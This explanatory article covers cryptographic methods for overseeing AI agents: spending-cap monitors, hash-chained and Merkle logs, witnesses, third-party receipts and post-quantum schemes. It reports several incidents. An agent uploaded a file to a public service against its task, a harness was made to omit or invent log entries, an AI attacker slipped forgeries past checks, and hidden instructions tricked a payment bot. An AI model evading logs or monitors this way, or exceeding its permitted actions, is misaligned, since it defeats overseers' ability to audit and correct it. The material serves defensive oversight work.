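# Cryptographic tools for AI oversight: post-quantum cryptography, indistinguishability obfuscation and smart contracts

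## What does AI oversight need that cryptography can supply?

Cryptography is the study of techniques for encoding, protecting and authenticating data. It already secures online payments and private messages. AI oversight means keeping an AI system within the limits set by its owners, its users or the law, and detecting when it exceeds them. Researchers have proposed using cryptographic tools for this work for about a decade. Some proposals need no more than signed logs, which any software company could keep today. Others depend on much newer mathematics, such as methods of scrambling a program so that people can run it without learning how it works.

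AI oversight has become a more practical concern because AI systems now often work as agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them read files, write to people and move money. Some agents have already lost large sums. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an attacker who hid a transfer instruction in a Morse-code message and obtained tokens worth about 150,000 dollars from a wallet that a bot controlled. Another agent, apparently by mistake, sent tokens worth about 450,000 dollars, by its operator's estimate, to a stranger who had asked for about 320 dollars.

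### Enforcement and recording

Oversight involves two jobs: stopping actions that break a rule (enforcement) and keeping reliable evidence of a system's actions so that somebody can examine them later (recording).

Computer security used both enforcement and audit logs long before AI agents existed. *Computer Security in the Real World* (Lampson, 2004) describes the usual arrangement, in which a small program called a guard controls access to a file or an account. The guard checks who is making a request and whether the rules allow it, then records the outcome in an audit log. Lampson gives the log more weight than most people would because he thinks detection and punishment matter more than prevention. Ordinary locks are poor, he argues, and burglars stay away mainly because the police might catch them. This reasoning applies well to a company, which has money and a reputation to lose, but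 less obviously to software, so an overseer worried about the AI system itself will probably rely more on enforcement.

The example used throughout is a company with an AI agent that orders supplies. The agent may read certain files and spend up to 1,000 dollars a day, and the company must log every action it takes for an outside auditor. Real systems come close to this. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes software for agents that pay automatically for web services. A server can charge any price, and an agent without a limit will pay it, so the software blocks payments that exceed a daily spending limit.

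A monitor that only watches a system's steps, and halts the system when the next step would break a rule, cannot enforce every rule. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that the rule must be a "safety property", which means that each run of the system counts as acceptable or unacceptable on its own and every violation occurs at a definite step. The spending cap and the restriction on files both qualify. To enforce the cap, the monitor keeps the day's running total *s* and allows the agent's requested payment *p* only if *s* + *p* ≤ 1,000.

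A monitor cannot enforce the rule "Nothing in the files may influence what the agent writes to suppliers." Whether information has leaked depends on what the agent would have written had the files been different, which cannot be determined from a single run. The monitor can only enforce a broader rule, such as a ban on all messages after the agent has opened a file, which would also block many harmless messages.

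Even a rule of the right kind needs a monitor that can track and block the relevant actions. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (2026), a review of payment systems for agents, warns that checks on single payments miss cumulative spending. With a limit of 100 dollars per payment and no running total, an agent can spend 5,000 dollars in fifty valid payments. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A payment service can refuse an agent's payment, but it cannot block an email that the agent sends by another route. For that email, an overseer can get at most a good record.

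### Three parties who might cheat

An outside attacker may break into the company's computers or plant text that tricks the agent into making a payment. The company may want to hide an embarrassing purchase from the auditor. The AI system may itself act against its instructions, either by mistake or because training gave it aims that nobody intended. *Governable AI* (2025) starts from this last possibility. Its formal proof treats the AI as the adversary and assumes, among other things, that keys, signatures and hashes are sound.

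A tool that stops one of these parties may not stop another. If the company encrypts the agent's connection to the payment service, an eavesdropper learns nothing useful about the payments. But the company still sees everything, and the agent can still make any request because it sits at one end of the connection. If the company instead digitally signs each log entry, outsiders can't forge entries, but the company can still sign a false one because it holds the signing key.

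A cap at the payment service works better against a misbehaving agent or an attacker who has taken the agent over. *APort Vault* (2026), a study of attacks on a payment agent, notes that a bad transfer can be stopped in two places: the model can not request it, or a check between the model and the payment tool can block it. Nearly all published measurements concern the model. A check outside the model is attractive because its result depends on the amount and the recipient, however cleverly the model was persuaded. But an attacker can still take 1,000 dollars a day if the rule doesn't name permitted recipients. The cap also doesn't bind the company if the company can raise it with a phone call.

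### Keys, signatures and hashes

Encryption uses a key to turn a readable message into a coded one. In the oldest schemes, sender and receiver share a single secret key. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel, 2021) gives the example of the Caesar cipher, which moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places, so with a key of 1, HELLO becomes IFMMP. But the two parties must first agree on the key without anyone overhearing.

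Public-key encryption, which dates from the 1970s, removes that difficulty. Each party generates a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message *m* with the public key *pk*, but only the holder of the secret key *sk* can recover it, by computing Dec(Enc(*m*, *pk*), *sk*) = *m*.

A digital signature also uses a key pair. The holder of the secret key computes a value from the message and the key, and anyone with the public key can check that value against the message. If the auditor knows the public key of the company's logging program, a valid signature shows that the holder of the matching secret key signed the entry and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the entry is true, or that a signed permission allows only what the user intended. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) examines payment permissions that agents pass to crypto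 wallets, and finds that a permission stays within the user's instructions only if it limits the recipient, the total amount and the time of execution. For example, a validly signed permission to pay up to 1,000 dollars, with no recipient or date, could be used to pay anyone at any time.

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, the hash, which serves as a fingerprint. If someone changes "paid 40 dollars" to "paid 400 dollars" in a log entry, the hash comes out completely different. Two things must be impractically hard: finding data that produces a given hash, and finding any two pieces of data with the same hash. (Merkle trees, which combine the hashes of many records into one, build on the same properties.)

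Finding any two messages with the same hash is easier than finding a message that matches a given hash. With a 256-bit hash, matching a given value takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. But *N* messages contain roughly *N*²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/2²⁵⁶, so some pair will probably match once *N* reaches about 2¹²⁸. An outsider who wants to replace an existing log entry has to match that entry's hash, but a company that writes its own log only needs to find a matching pair, since it can prepare an honest entry and a false entry together and swap them later.

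### Assumptions, reductions and bits

Almost all of this rests on hardness assumptions, which are unproven claims that a certain mathematical problem takes too long to solve. RSA, a widely used public-key scheme, depends on factoring being hard. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, or proved that none exists. Newer schemes rely on other problems, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

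Cryptographers can prove a security reduction, an argument that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve the hard problem. For example, log entries may be long, so in practice a program signs the hash of an entry instead of the entry itself. Suppose a forger produces a valid signature on an entry that the company never signed. If the forged entry has the same hash as one that the company did sign, the forger has found two pieces of data with the same hash, which breaks the hash function. Otherwise, the forger has signed a new hash without the secret key, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. So if the hash function and the signature scheme are both sound, the combination is sound.

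A reduction shows that the scheme is hard to break if the problem is hard to solve, though sometimes by a smaller margin. If turning a forger into a problem-solver multiplies the work by 2³⁰, then a problem that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve guarantees only that forgery takes at least 2⁹⁸. The argument also covers only the attacks it describes, and the forger described above can't steal the key.

Cryptographers measure strength in those powers of two. A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* calls 128 bits the modern minimum and puts it at roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ operations. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years, several hundred times the age of the universe. At 80 bits, a level the US standards body NIST no longer considers adequate, the same machine would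 finish in two weeks.

The key length needed for a given level of security depends on the scheme. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* tabulates NIST's guidance, in which 128 bits of security requires a 128-bit key for AES, the standard shared-key cipher, but a 3,072-bit number for schemes that depend on factoring, because factoring methods are far quicker than trying every possibility. These security levels are estimates, and a better attack would lower them. The guidance also needs updating as schemes change. In a draft revision of its key-management guidance, NIST (2025) added its new quantum-resistant algorithms and a separate set of security categories for them.

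### Secure on paper and secure in use

A cryptographic scheme may fail in use even if the assumption behind its security holds. Garfinkel lists ways to read a message despite flawless encryption. A spy can steal the recipient's secret key, trick the sender into using the wrong public key, or install malware on either device. The developer of the application may also have misrepresented how it encrypts messages.

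Lampson thinks that because cryptography can be nearly perfect, people expect the same of computers in general and forget that secure systems are complicated and that security gets in the way of other things they want. His remedy starts from the trusted computing base, which he defines as the hardware, software and setup information on which a system's security depends. For oversight, the definition has to include people as well because, as Lampson remarks, bribing an insider is very often the easiest way in.

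The 1,000-dollar cap depends on the payment service's code, the stored running total, the clock that determines when a new day starts, the setting that holds the figure 1,000, and every employee who can edit that setting. A fault in any of them defeats the cap even though every signature remains valid. *Signed but Unbound* (2026), another analysis of agents' payments, explicitly treats three things as trustworthy, namely the payer's key, the payment contracts as deployed, and the component that turns the user's instructions into a signed message. It assumes that every other party may be hostile. It does not model manipulation of the agent before anyone signs.

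The log's trusted computing base includes whatever observes the agent's actions. That component has to observe all of them, because a log that is impossible to alter can still lack an entry the auditor needs. *Holding Agents Accountable* reports that an OpenAI agent in training uploaded a workbook to a public file-hosting service although its task called for local files. The paper's software cannot yet extract the destination of such a transfer from arbitrary code.

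### Where the idea came from

Garfinkel's survey is the early overview of this area. It followed a 2016 workshop on blockchains at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Vitalik Buterin, who wrote the Ethereum blockchain's white paper. Garfinkel wrote most of the text in 2017 and published it in 2021. The survey mainly covers blockchains and computing on confidential data, with a three-page appendix on AI.

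The appendix outlines several ideas that appear in later proposals. Cryptographic proofs might let states verify agreements about AI without exposing secrets. Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data while it stays encrypted, might confine an AI system to an encrypted environment until someone with the key releases it. Garfinkel takes this idea from a 2017 essay by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask. He was cautious about these uses. He thought it possible but "probably not very likely" that contracts in code would help enforce international agreements on AI, and he noted that blockchains had far too little computing power to run any serious AI system. He mentioned program obfuscation but set it aside. The appendix does not consider an agent with money to spend.

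Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) survey the current state of the field in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, with agents at the centre. They argue that filters on what a model reads and writes will be inadequate as agents gain autonomy and access to infrastructure, and that cryptographic tools can provide assurance for the whole system. They also conclude that cryptography and AI have barely begun to be integrated.

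Much of the survey by Allen and colleagues concerns ways to show that a given output really came from a given program and input. A blockchain does this by having many computers repeat the work, and a program that it stores and runs is called a smart contract. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that a computation was correct, without revealing anything else. Attested hardware is a chip that signs a report of the software it is running. Allen and colleagues stress that attested hardware requires trust in the chip maker and in whoever guards the machine, while proofs rely only on assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. All of these methods can help show that a model was run correctly, but they don't prevent the model itself from behaving badly.

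The table sets these tools beside the two jobs, using the supply-ordering agent as the test.

| Tool | Job it could do | Party it constrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, tamper-evident log | Recording | The company, once it has handed over a fingerprint of the log; outsiders without the key | Actions that never reach the log, and false entries |
| Post-quantum encryption and signatures | Support for both jobs | An outside attacker, including one with a quantum computer | Anything done by a party that holds the keys |
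| Program obfuscation | Enforcement, by hiding a key or a check inside a program | Whoever holds the program, possibly the company or the AI system | Use of a different program without the check |
| Smart contract | Enforcement of payment rules, with a public record | The AI agent; also the company, if it cannot change the code | Money and actions outside the blockchain |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Recording, as evidence of which computation ran | The company | False inputs, and a model that behaves badly when run correctly |
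| Attested hardware | Both | The company as operator of the machine; outside attackers who work through software | Physical attacks, and a dishonest chip maker |

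## How can an AI system's actions be recorded so that nobody can rewrite the record?

The company in the example could start by signing each log entry separately. An intruder can still delete the record of a 400-dollar payment without invalidating the other signatures, and the company can replace any entry because it holds the signing key.

### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain ties each entry to all the entries before it. The logging program joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the result. *Mandato* (2026), a design for holding agents to digitally signed permissions, uses essentially this formula:

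*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* ∥ *rᵢ*)

Here *rᵢ* is entry number *i*, H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Changing entry 3 changes *h₃*, which changes *h₄*, and so on up to the latest hash, called the head of the chain. Deleting or swapping entries also changes the head. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agents' runs, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta, who devised it for timestamping documents.

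A company that keeps its own hash chain can still change entry 3, recompute every later hash and sign everything again. This can be detected only if somebody outside the company already holds a copy of the chain's latest hash. If the auditor receives that hash every evening, she can detect any later change to the entries up to that evening.

Changes to the newest entry in a hash chain can go undetected, because no later entry carries that entry's hash. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. Checking the chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those made to the final entry.

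### Proving that one entry is in the log

The auditor needs every later entry, or at least its hash, to check a single payment against the head of a chain. In a log of 1,048,576 actions, those hashes can take up more than 33 million bytes. A Merkle tree reduces this to 640 bytes.

The program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. Eight entries give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines that hash with the three supplied hashes in turn, and compares the result with the root. To pass off a false entry, the company would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

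Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, which at 32 bytes each is 640 bytes. Jing Zhang's *Right to History* (2026) reports 448-byte proofs for a log of 10,000 agent actions. That is 14 hashes, as expected for a log with between 2¹³ and 2¹⁴ entries.

The tree also supports a consistency proof, which shows that a later log consists of the earlier log, unchanged, followed by any new entries. Suppose the auditor kept the root of the first four entries and the log now has eight. The old root is also the root of the new tree's left half, so the company needs to supply only one hash, covering entries 5 to 8. The auditor combines the old root with that hash and checks that the result matches the new root. If the company has altered entry 2, it cannot produce a hash that works. Other log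 sizes can take more hashes, but their number grows only with the logarithm of the log's length.

### Timestamps and witnesses

A root doesn't reliably show when it was created, so the company sends it to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the two together. The authority sees only a hash and learns nothing about the purchases. If the auditor trusts the authority, she can be confident that every entry under that root existed by that time. A company that invents a March purchase in June would have no March timestamp for it, although it could have entered a false purchase in March and had it timestamped then.

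*Mandato* plans to use timestamps and seals from providers with "qualified" status under eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification and signatures. This status gives the timestamps and seals a legal presumption of integrity.

The company could also keep two logs and, for example, show the tax auditor one that includes a 5,000-dollar payment and the safety auditor one that omits it. Every signature and proof would be valid in both logs, so neither auditor could detect this "split view" alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log at ten positions and found that checks on a single log never exposed the fork, while comparison with roots already published on a blockchain exposed all ten.

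Independent witnesses can make the same comparison without a blockchain. A witness stores the latest root it has seen from a log and signs a new root only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Auditors then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

The number of signatures auditors should require depends on the number of witnesses. If there are five witnesses and auditors require two signatures, the company can send one root to one pair and a conflicting root to another pair without corrupting anyone. If auditors require three, any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the company must corrupt at least one. If they require four, it must corrupt at least three, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

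### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

The web already depends on logs of this kind. A browser checks that it has reached the real site using a certificate, a signed statement that a key belongs to an address. Organisations called certification authorities issue these, and a careless one can give a certificate to someone who doesn't own the address. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify public logs in which anyone can look for such certificates. They intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in the logs, which would force the authorities to submit every certificate they issue.

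The logs helped expose a serious lapse in 2025. Cloudflare, which runs a widely used internet directory service at the address 1.1.1.1, reported that the Croatian authority Fina had issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina told Cloudflare that it had made them for internal testing and entered the wrong addresses. An outsider made the matter public on 3 September 2025, when three of the certificates were still valid (Youfu Zhang, 2025, *Incident Report*). The discussion that followed Zhang's report turned up another suspect certificate, for an address assigned to Oracle.

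However, the first of the twelve certificates was about nineteen months old by then. Public logging had not stopped Fina from issuing it, and Cloudflare learned of the problem from outsiders, although it could have searched the logs for its own address. *Certificate Chaos and the Case for Automated Posture Management*, a blog post by Cloudflare's competitor Akamai, blames Cloudflare's reliance on manual review. An agent's overspending could likewise go unnoticed for a year, even with a perfect log, if nobody adds up the payments.

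### Logs built for AI agents

Several groups have adapted these methods to agents. The flight recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues stores each action in eight fields, including what the model proposed, the rules the software checked, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning varies in form between models and may be confidential.

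The overhead was small. The median time to record an action was 47.6 microseconds, against 20.3 for a plain text log, and each entry took 512 bytes instead of 272. About one entry in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the program was closing a batch and preparing to publish the batch's root. These figures come from simulated work on one computer, though a replay of five real coding sessions showed the same pattern. An agent typically spends much longer waiting for its model to reply.

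Jing Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, also checks permissions and keeps a budget for each agent. Its median time to handle an action is under 1.3 milliseconds. It runs on the user's own computer and protects the log from the agent, but somebody with full control of the machine, as the company has in the running example, can stop PunkGo and rebuild the tree.

A model provider could similarly sign a hash of the prompt, a hash of the reply, the model's name and the time. A customer could then prove what the provider had sent, but not that the named model wrote it, because the provider could sign the output of a cheaper model. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (2026) proposes a small "route receipt" that identifies the model behind a response and records whether the provider fell back on another. A receipt with only the required fields has no signature, so the customer has to trust the provider that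 it is accurate. *NovaFabric* signs the record of a whole agent session, then adds a trusted timestamp and a Merkle log.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. For remote biometric identification, the log must cover at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

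Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures or tamper evidence, so an ordinary database that the company can edit might satisfy its wording. Jing Zhang adds that Article 19 requires companies to keep logs for at least six months.

Technical standards may require more. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, would require agents' audit records to be tamper-evident (cited in Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). But the draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Two dedicated standards on AI logging were also awaiting approval that month. Whether the Act covers an agent depends on what the agent is for, and one that only orders supplies would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

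### False and missing entries

The methods described so far protect an entry only once it has been written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the entry is false from the start. They studied harnesses, the software that runs an agent, calls its tools and usually writes its log. They gave one harness a hash chain over its own log and then made it record events falsely. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

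Omissions also happen without sabotage. SWE-agent, a popular coding harness, rejects any reply that calls several tools at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its logs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Dai and colleagues also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

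Reading a log more carefully helps only a little in detecting tampering. Dai and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each and asked AI examiners and a human panel to spot the changes. One AI examiner flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the originals. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered logs but also 42 percent of the originals. The human panel caught 37 percent of the altered logs.

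Zhao proves that no method of reading the company's log can close this gap. Suppose the company claims that every payment its agent made in March went to an approved supplier. In one scenario, the agent made 200 payments, all to approved suppliers, and the log contains all 200. In another, it also paid an unapproved recipient, and the company left that payment out. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the log gives the same result in both scenarios. If it confirms the claim, it is wrong in the second. Refuting the claim is easier, because one authentic record of a payment to an unapproved recipient is enough.

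*Mandato* claims that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This is true if completeness means that nobody has removed an entry since the last checkpoint, but the auditor cannot verify that every action reached the log.

### Records that somebody else writes

One remedy is to record actions at the point where the agent connects to its tools or the network. *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) puts a wrapper there that signs a receipt for each tool call, and claims that "an agent cannot perform an undetected operation". This holds only if the agent cannot bypass the wrapper, and an agent that can run arbitrary commands may be able to open its own network connection.

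*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) uses similar receipts to catch a model that invents a tool call or fails to mention one. The receipts help guard against a model's mistakes, but the company still runs the software that issues them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires trust in the operator.

Dai and colleagues provide the best test of boundary logging. They kept a second record, outside the harness, of all traffic with the model, every process started and every file changed. The harness could reach the network only through the program that logged this traffic. They compared the two records in both directions. On 84 runs with comparison rules fixed in advance, they caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on the unaltered logs. But an AI attacker that knew the rules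 got 35 forgeries through by repeating sentences already in the log. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in the next round failed.

The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the result may not carry over to agents that run for weeks. The method also assumes that whoever runs the second record is honest. Dai and colleagues reduced that dependence by obtaining the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. But the provider's copies cover only traffic with the model, not the payment itself, which happens elsewhere.

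The service that receives an agent's request can also sign a receipt for it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol for this called Sello. The service signs a short description of what the agent asked for and what happened, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log with witnesses. Neither the agent nor the company that runs it has the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt. Anyone who steals the key can put any date on a forged receipt, so under Sello, receipts from a revoked key are judged by when the log accepted them. Each receipt is 467 bytes and took about 0.45 milliseconds to create on a laptop, in a test with a simulated log and no network delay.

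Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. A service can collude with the company, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts. The public log may also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten will pass their checks. Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. Payments suit the approach better because money has to pass through a payment service to reach a supplier, and these services already keep records.

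Numbering the entries can reveal missing ones, but only if the company doesn't control the numbering. If the company's program assigns the numbers, it can drop an action before numbering it and leave no gap. If the payment service numbers every payment from the agent's account, a log that jumps from 46 to 48 is missing a payment. The auditor also needs to get the final number for the period from the service, because the company could otherwise delete the last entries without leaving a gap.

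The strongest arrangement would copy the rule that Laurie and colleagues want browsers to adopt. The payment service would refuse any request that came without proof that a witnessed log already contained it. Each payment would then have to wait for the log. Figuera suggests avoiding this wait by sending receipts to the log in the background, but then a payment can go through before anyone has recorded it publicly.

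### What the auditor can conclude about the spending agent

Suppose the company enforces the 1,000-dollar cap in its own software, and its log for 4 March contains eleven payments totalling 870 dollars. The signatures are valid, and witnesses signed the root that night. The auditor can conclude that the company committed to those eleven entries on 4 March and has not changed them since, but she can't yet tell whether the agent kept to its cap.

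The auditor then obtains the payment service's receipts for the agent's account, numbered 301 to 312. They show twelve payments totalling 1,120 dollars. The log omits one payment of 250 dollars, and the account exceeded the cap. If only the agent can use the account, the agent broke the rule. If an employee shares it, the auditor knows that the log and the receipts disagree but not who made the unlogged payment. Zhao likewise classifies an unlogged email from a shared account as "undecidable".

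Other claims need different kinds of records. Zhao pays particular attention to human approval, because an agent's chat window may log that somebody clicked "confirm" without keeping any evidence of what they agreed to.

| Claim by the company | Record needed besides its own log | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never spent more than 1,000 dollars in a day | Numbered receipts from each payment service, with the final number | Payments from an account that the company did not disclose |
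| The agent opened only permitted files | An access log from a file server that the agent's operators can't alter | Use of copies kept elsewhere |
| A person approved every payment | Approvals that name the recipient and the amount, stored where neither the agent nor its operators can write | Whether the person understood the request |
| The agent bought what the log describes | Invoices and delivery records from suppliers | Collusion between the company and a supplier |

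Unlike a payment, opening a file need not involve an outside party. If the company also runs the file server, its own log may be the only evidence. Making the log tamper-evident still has some value, because a company that wants to hide something must falsify the entry before the next root goes to the witnesses, and at that point it may not know which entries an auditor will ask about.

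## Why would oversight need post-quantum cryptography, and how does it work?

The logs, receipts and payment permissions described so far depend on digital signatures as well as hashes. Common signature schemes rely on the difficulty of factoring or of a related problem about elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer could solve both. Post-quantum cryptography uses schemes that run on ordinary computers and that cryptographers expect to resist quantum attacks too. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, caution that nobody has proved this resistance. Nobody knows an efficient quantum method for solving the problems behind these schemes, but somebody could still find one.

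### What a quantum computer could break

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can hold a combination of many values at once. Reading them gives only one result, so the machine can't try every key at once and report the right one. It needs an algorithm that makes the wrong answers cancel out. In 1994 Peter Shor found such an algorithm for working out how often a sequence repeats.

Finding the period of a repeating sequence is enough to factor a number. For example, dividing the powers of 2 by 21 leaves remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the same six repeat, so the period is 6. Half the period is 3, and 2³ = 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. Some starting numbers don't work, so the method may take more than one try. An ordinary computer has no practical way to find the period for a 2,048-bit RSA number. *Building Shor's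 Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the same route from period to factors for RSA-2048 in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

An elliptic-curve key pair consists of a secret number *k* and a public point *Q*, which is a fixed point *G* added to itself *k* times. Computing *Q* from *k* is quick, but ordinary computers have no practical way to compute *k* from *Q*. Adding *a* copies of *G* to *b* copies of *Q* gives results that repeat as *a* and *b* vary, and the period of this pattern reveals *k*. Because a large-scale quantum computer could find such periods efficiently, it would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, as *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) notes.

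Hashes and shared-key ciphers such as AES have no such pattern to exploit. The best general attack is Grover's algorithm, which searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps, so finding a 128-bit AES key takes about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Żarski and colleagues point out that these steps must run one after another. If each step took a microsecond, one machine would need about 585,000 years, and a million machines would need about 585 years, because the time falls only with the square root of the number of machines. NIST still approves AES-128, although several agencies recommend AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time.

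A 256-bit hash still offers about 128 bits of security against a quantum computer searching for an input that matches a given hash. In theory, a quantum computer could find two inputs with the same hash in about 2⁸⁵ steps, but the method needs an impractically large memory. The hash chains and Merkle trees in an agent's log would therefore remain secure, but a quantum computer could forge ordinary signatures on their roots.

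### Two harms with different deadlines

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a quantum computer can recover the key, a tactic known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The traffic might be a year of log data that the company sends its auditor, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that an AI developer copies between two data centres. AES encrypts the files, but the two ends usually agree on the AES key through an elliptic-curve exchange. Anyone who recorded that exchange could later use a quantum computer to work out the key. Switching to a post-quantum scheme in 2030 would not protect data recorded before then.

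The mathematician Michele Mosca suggested adding the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years the switch will take. If the total exceeds the time until a capable machine exists, some data will be exposed. Audit data containing suppliers' prices might stay sensitive for seven years. If the company starts in late 2026 and takes three years to switch, all its audit data is safe only if no such machine appears before late 2036. It is harder to judge how long model weights must stay secret. A model may be obsolete in three years, but a thief could still misuse it if it has dangerous capabilities.

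The deadline for replacing signatures is later because an attacker can't forge them until they have a quantum computer. They could then compute the secret signing key from the public key. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, warns that such a machine could "take control of or impersonate devices, systems, and people". In the running example, an attacker could sign payment permissions, invent receipts, install malicious firmware (the software built into a device) or imitate the signed report of an attested chip. The company could also use such a machine to forge the timestamping authority's signature and backdate an entry. Even without one, it could disown a genuine but embarrassing entry by claiming that somebody had forged it.

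Once they leave the factory, some devices can't update the code that checks firmware signatures. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST advises using quantum-resistant signatures in these devices from the start if they will stay in service for many years.

Post-quantum schemes protect keys and signatures but do not affect how an AI system behaves. If an attacker tricks an AI agent into paying a stranger, a post-quantum signature on the payment request will be just as valid as an ordinary one.

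### Learning with errors

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two parties set up a shared key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. ML-KEM and ML-DSA depend on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations that each carry a small random error.

A toy version has two secret numbers, *x* = 4 and *y* = 7. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 17 counts. The owner of the secret publishes three approximate equations:

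3*x* + 5*y* ≈ 14

6*x* + 2*y* ≈ 3

2*x* + 7*y* ≈ 6

The exact values are 13, 4 and 6, so the errors are +1, −1 and 0. Someone who ignores the errors and solves the first two equations gets *x* = 3 and *y* = 1. These values are wrong and give 13 in the third equation instead of 6.

With two unknowns, an attacker can try all nine combinations of errors in the first two equations, and only the true secret then fits the third to within 1. ML-KEM-768, the middle-sized version of ML-KEM, uses 768 unknowns, arithmetic modulo 3,329 and errors between −2 and 2, so trying every combination of errors is infeasible. Much better attacks treat the problem as a search for short or nearby points in a lattice, but Żarski and colleagues note that the computation these attacks require still grows exponentially.

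A sender can use the same equations to encrypt a bit. She adds the first and third equations to get 5*x* + 12*y* ≈ 3. To send a 0, she sends the numbers 5, 12 and 3. To send a 1, she adds 8, which is about half of 17, to the 3 and sends 5, 12 and 11. The owner of the secret computes 5 × 4 + 12 × 7 = 104, which is 2 modulo 17. The difference between 11 and 2 is 9, which is close to 8, so the bit was a 1. An eavesdropper could try all eight ways of combining three equations, but a real scheme has far too many combinations to try, and the sender also adds fresh errors.

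### Setting up a shared key with ML-KEM

Suppose the agent's software needs a private connection to the payment service. It creates a key pair and sends the public key, which is a set of approximate equations and takes 1,184 bytes in ML-KEM-768. The service generates a random 256-bit value, encrypts its bits much as in the toy example, and sends back the 1,088-byte result. The agent's software uses its secret key to recover the value, rounding away the errors. The chance that the errors add up to a wrong result is about 1 in 2¹⁶⁴. Both sides then derive the same 256-bit key from the value, which a cipher such as AES uses to protect the rest of the conversation.

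The software also encrypts the recovered value again and compares the result with what it received. Without this check, an attacker could send slightly malformed messages and learn about the secret by seeing which ones failed. If the two don't match, the software continues with a random key that is useless to the attacker.

ML-KEM's keys are small because it uses a structured lattice, whose regularity allows it to be described with 2,304 coefficients instead of 589,824. FrodoKEM-976, a comparable scheme without that structure, has a public key of 15,632 bytes. But the structure may also help attackers. According to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*, Anthropic said in November 2026 that an algorithm it had developed lowered its long-term confidence in both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

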